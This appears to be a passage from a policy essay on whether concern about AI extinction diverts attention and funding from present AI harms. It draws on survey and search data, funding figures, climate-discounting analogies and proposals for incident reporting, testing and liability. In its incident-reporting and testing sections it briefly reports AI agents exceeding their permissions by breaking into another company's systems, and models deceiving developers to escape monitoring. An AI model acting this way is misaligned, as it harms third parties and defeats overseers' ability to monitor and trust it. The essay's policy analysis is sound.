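This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But people can raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a legislature has to divide a fixed number of session days among issues. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading a few headlines, not after years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding,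 expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

Records of public attention support the same conclusion as the experiments. Interest in extinction jumped in spring 2023, when thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development and Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Google searches for the best-known critics of present harms mostly held steady or rose afterwards. In a simple statistical model of those searches, more interest in extinction was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model doesn't rule out a common cause for both kinds of search, such as ChatGPT, which *Examining Popular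 Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests may have caused both the surge of investment in AI and the surge of worry about it.

Neither searches nor surveys measure how lawmakers use their time. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of publicity about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at an international summit held by the UK a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were about dangers related to extinction. The organisers said other bodies were already handling bias and misinformation.

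American state governments show even less sign that long-term risk has diverted attention from present harms. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. Eleven mentioned discrimination and eight mentioned fraud or scams. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, although 48% of the research papers used for comparison did. The committees described AI's benefits in more depth than its risks in every sector, and in New Jersey 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry. If anything drew the committees' attention away from present harms, it was more likely enthusiasm for the technology than fear of extinction.

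Counting mentions is a rough method, and it can't show what the committees would have written if nobody had talked about extinction. The same limit applies to *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which examines what members of 33 parliaments say about AI and work. Lost jobs and insecure incomes make up 53% of what they say about threats, so politicians do discuss Mollick's main concern. But debates about work probably wouldn't dwell on extinction anyway.

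Campaigners worried about extinction may have a reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues more generally that one worry about AI tends to strengthen another. That is plausible for voters, who may come to support strict testing because a chatbot harmed a child they know, but less plausible for a foundation dividing its annual budget.

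### Money and staff

The available funding totals for the two sides differ in what they count and over what period. Thorstad cites a 2024 news report that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause, had received more than $600 million to work on existential risk from AI. That money came from a one-off gift of cryptocurrency in 2021, not a yearly budget. The $336 million that AlgorithmWatch attributes to Open Philanthropy is one funder's total over several years. Ten American foundations promised more than $200 million in November 2023 for work on AI's present effects, without saying over how long.

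Individual grants are smaller but easier to compare over time. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so these increases may partly reflect decisions made before spring 2023. They are still evidence against the fear that such groups would quickly lose their funding.

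Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy. McAleese listed the organisations in the field and estimated how many people each employed. A similar estimate for present harms would depend on who was counted. The total would be small if it included only the staff of a few dozen campaign groups, but very large if it also included data-protection officials, employment lawyers and banks' fraud teams.

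So these figures can't show which side has too much money. They also can't show diversion, which would require evidence that funders moved money from one side to the other. The money could instead have come from pandemic work, global health, or a donor's savings.

### Aid or emission cuts

Climate economists had a similar argument about whether rich countries should help poor people now or protect those people's descendants from warming. Thomas Schelling, a Nobel-winning American economist, pointed out in the 1990s that most of those with the most to lose from warming live in poor countries, and that their descendants will probably be much better off than they are. Anyone willing to make sacrifices for those descendants should therefore ask whether the money would do more good for poor people alive today. Development also protects against warming, since richer countries depend less on farming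 and can afford sea walls and hospitals.

Schelling's argument does not depend on pure time preference. If people in a poor country become seven times richer over a century, a dollar given to them now does more good than a dollar of damage avoided at the end of that century, by a factor of seven if η is 1 and about 50 if η is 2.

In 2004 the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg turned the idea into an exercise. His Copenhagen Consensus project asked eight economists, including Schelling, how they would spend an imaginary $50 billion on the world's problems. They ranked controlling HIV and AIDS first and three proposals for cutting emissions last.

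Defenders of emission cuts reply that no such budget exists. A carbon tax takes money from drivers and power companies, and a government that abolishes it does not send the savings to clinics in Malawi. Lomborg's ranking is useful to somebody who can spend the money on either, but it doesn't show that a country without a carbon tax is helping the poor. As with Nordhaus's sea wall, somebody has to pay for the alternative.

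Climate and development budgets sometimes compete. Rich countries count much of the climate finance they give poor countries as development aid, so a grant for a wind farm can displace one for a school. Other measures have both present and long-term benefits. Closing a coal-fired power station, for example, spares people nearby from its smoke now and reduces later warming.

Present and long-term work can also end up competing because people believe they compete. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a career climate campaigner, describes how campaigners long treated adaptation, such as flood defences, as a kind of surrender. Al Gore dismissed adaptation in 1992 and had changed his mind by 2008, but it remains underfunded. The essay warns people in AI safety against treating society's ability to absorb shocks as a rival to preventing them.

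Like Lomborg's economists, the foundation with $10 million for AI work has to choose what to fund. A legislature considering whether to make developers test their models is more like one considering a carbon tax, because the developers would pay most of the cost and dropping the rule would not free that money for victims of fraud.

### Present harms that could build up

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It suggests caring about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the fullest account of one connection. Most writers on AI catastrophe imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative route, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it would once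 have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which a catastrophe occurs without any single AI system causing it or having it as a goal. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Hackers have broken into millions of household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

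Each step makes the next worse. For example, losing power for a week is a smaller problem in a country where people believe the emergency broadcasts. Adding up the harms one at a time could therefore underestimate them.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that the modern world is much more closely connected. Covid, for example, spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Most economies then recovered, however, so Covid is evidence that a shock can spread around the world but not that it can cause a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, though the paper doesn't estimate a probability for either.

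An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), makes the more modest claim that present AI can make other existential risks worse. Other writers describe a gradual loss of control in which companies and governments come to need people less as workers, soldiers or taxpayers, and so stop serving them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the convincing versions of this scenario depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gathering power. If so, alignment research would still be needed to prevent some gradual catastrophes.

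If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms also lowers the chance of catastrophe, but a donor dividing money between present and long-term work still has to ask which reduces the risk more. The donor in the earlier example can either prevent 20,000 deaths from present harms or cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. With δ at 0.1%, that cut is worth about 108,000 expected lives, so the work on present harms would also have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 in a million to be equally good. With δ at zero, it would have to lower the chance by almost the full one in a million.

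Accepting the accumulative argument would also mean putting some present harms ahead of others, since, as Kasirzadeh accepts, not every social risk could become existential. Somebody persuaded by it would fund work to secure power grids and protect elections before helping doctors who have lost their skill at spotting growths in the bowel, and a family wrongly refused benefits might get nothing. That would not satisfy people who put present harms first because the victims have rights.

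Kasirzadeh wants central oversight of the most advanced AI, roughly like that for nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators who watch for harms building up in different sectors and share what they find. Both kinds of oversight could use some of the same information, and people can agree on collecting it more easily than on which risks to fear.

### What discounting experts agree on

Experts on discounting agree more than the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus suggests. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 200 economists who had published on the subject, asking what rate to use over more than a century and, separately, for their values of δ, η and expected growth. The median rate was 2%. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 10%, compared with −3% to 27% in Martin Weitzman's 2001 survey of more than 2,000 economists. More than three-quarters of the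 2018 group would accept 2%, and 92% would be comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, then put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting. They found 46 of them, and 29 replied:

| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 197 | 29 |
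| People who gave any numbers | 185 | 15 |
| Discount rate, median | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| δ, median | 0.5% | 0 |
| δ, mean | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| η, median | 1.0 | 1.3 |

All but one of the philosophers who gave a range would accept 2%, but at most 15 gave one. The 14 who gave no numbers may include those who most dislike the approach.

The two groups reached similar discount rates for different reasons. Philosophers gave later wellbeing more weight, which lowers the rate, but were also more averse to inequality, which raises it if later people are richer. Nesje and colleagues ran an updated version of Nordhaus's DICE model with each group's typical values, a δ of 0.5% and an η of 1 for economists, and 0.075% and 1.25 for philosophers. With growth of 2%, the Ramsey rule gives rates of 2.5% and about 2.6%. Both runs limited warming to about 1.4 °C at the end of the century and put the damage from a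 tonne of carbon dioxide at slightly more than $200 in 2020.

The two groups differed more in their written comments. Economists mostly wanted to improve the formula, for instance by allowing for uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature, while philosophers more often wanted to replace it with rights or duties. One philosopher would set η at zero for wrongful harm to later generations, including climate change, and at 1.5 for everything else. Another appealed to the Confucian idea that love may properly weaken with distance, which supports a δ that starts above zero and falls away over a few generations. The published version, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023), warns that the agreement hides important differences.

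Those differences would matter for extinction, which neither survey asked about. Two advisers could both recommend a 2% discount rate, one with a δ of zero, an η of 1 and expected growth of 2%, and the other with a δ of 2% and no expected growth. They would value a dollar of damage in 2126 identically. But growth discounting does not apply when the loss is counted in lives, so in the donor's case the first adviser would value the cut in extinction risk at about 100 million lives and the second at 13,000, fewer than the 20,000 deaths from present harms. The choice of average also matters, because the donor should reduce extinction risk at either group's median δ but prevent the present deaths at either group's mean, which a few high answers pull up.

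So people who disagree about δ can agree on a carbon price, but they can't expect to agree on a budget for AI. Any agreement on AI has to be about particular measures.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that researchers worried about bias and researchers worried about superintelligence could work together on selected policies while still disagreeing about everything else. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, a priest and an atheist can both vote for a law against murder.

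Ordinary risk management is a more formal alternative. A chemical company plans both for a spill next month and for its whole business becoming unviable, and its managers don't treat these as rival beliefs. They estimate how likely and how bad each danger is, then decide whether to accept it, reduce it, insure against it or stop the activity. Applying this to AI would at least make both sides state their estimates. Some critics would refuse because they think even listing extinction as a risk gives AI companies a political victory. Stix and Maas's approach requires less of them, since nobody has to estimate a probability before supporting a rule.

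**Incident reporting** is the easiest of the three candidates to support. Suppose a medical chatbot seriously harms one patient in 100,000. A clinic with 1,000 patients has about a 1% chance of seeing a case, and if it saw one, it would probably think it was a fluke. A regulator collecting reports from 1,000 such clinics could expect to see ten. The same office could collect cases in which an AI agent exceeded its permissions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

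The two sides would argue about what has to be reported. The European Union's AI Act counts breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models concentrates on catastrophic risk, and also covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. A reporting system limited to injuries would miss a deception that hurt nobody, and one limited to catastrophic risk would miss harms such as a family losing its benefits.

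Independent testing has some political support. Migineishvili and colleagues found that state committees repeatedly recommended assessing AI systems before and after release, and half of the committees' reports raised concerns about unequal performance between groups. An outside tester might send a hiring program pairs of applications that differ only in the name, then give an AI agent a task it can finish only by breaking a rule. Both tests require access to the system and legal protection for the tester, and the company must not be able to choose which results to publish. An office created on these recommendations could therefore also look for AI with its own goals, even if the committees behind it never mentioned that risk.

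That depends on how lawmakers write the rule. Many of the committees left "high-risk" undefined. If it comes to mean systems that decide about jobs, loans and benefits, the rule would not cover a powerful model used only inside an AI company. Testers' time is also limited, and testing for bias requires different people from testing for dangerous capabilities. Bias often appears only when a particular bank or hospital uses a system on its own customers or patients, while tests for dangerous capabilities are most useful before anyone outside the company has access to the model.

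Making developers liable for the damage they cause helps present victims most directly, because developers have to compensate them. It also gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but only up to what it can lose. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage to others. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $100 million on a precaution, even one that would prevent the full $10 billion in expected damage.

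The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested narrowing this gap with punitive damages. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add damages for the larger risk the developer took. A company whose agent broke into another firm's computers would pay for the break-in and for the greater harm the agent might have done. Compulsory insurance could also help, if insurers were willing to price the risk. Under both proposals, lawsuits by present victims would provide some protection against later failures, but courts would still have to estimate the same disputed probabilities.

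Both sides can gain from these measures even if the best specialised measure would do more for each goal. Suppose one funder has $5 million for present harms and another has $5 million for alignment, and that a dollar spent on incident reporting does 60% as much for each goal as a dollar spent on that goal alone. If they pool their $10 million, each gets the equivalent of $6 million for its own cause. Both gain whenever the figure is above 50% for each goal. Nobody has measured this figure for any of the three measures, and it would probably fall once a reporting office had the staff it needed.

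### Where interests still part

For people concerned with present harm, the drawbacks of pausing the development of more powerful models outweigh the benefits. Criminals can clone voices with existing models, and a pause would not take those models away. It might give schools and regulators time to catch up, but it could also delay medicines for people who are ill now. For someone who expects people to lose control of AI within a few years, the extra time might be more valuable than any other measure.

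Research on the theory of alignment divides the two sides just as sharply. Some of it concerns how to control systems far more capable than any that exist, which does nothing for a person cheated by a chatbot this year. Much of what present victims want would likewise do little to reduce long-term risk. In the parliaments that *Meeting the Coming Wave* covers, the largest topic under regulation was protection for copyright, media and creative work, at 36%. Paying illustrators for the use of their pictures may be fair, but it would do almost nothing to keep an advanced system under control.
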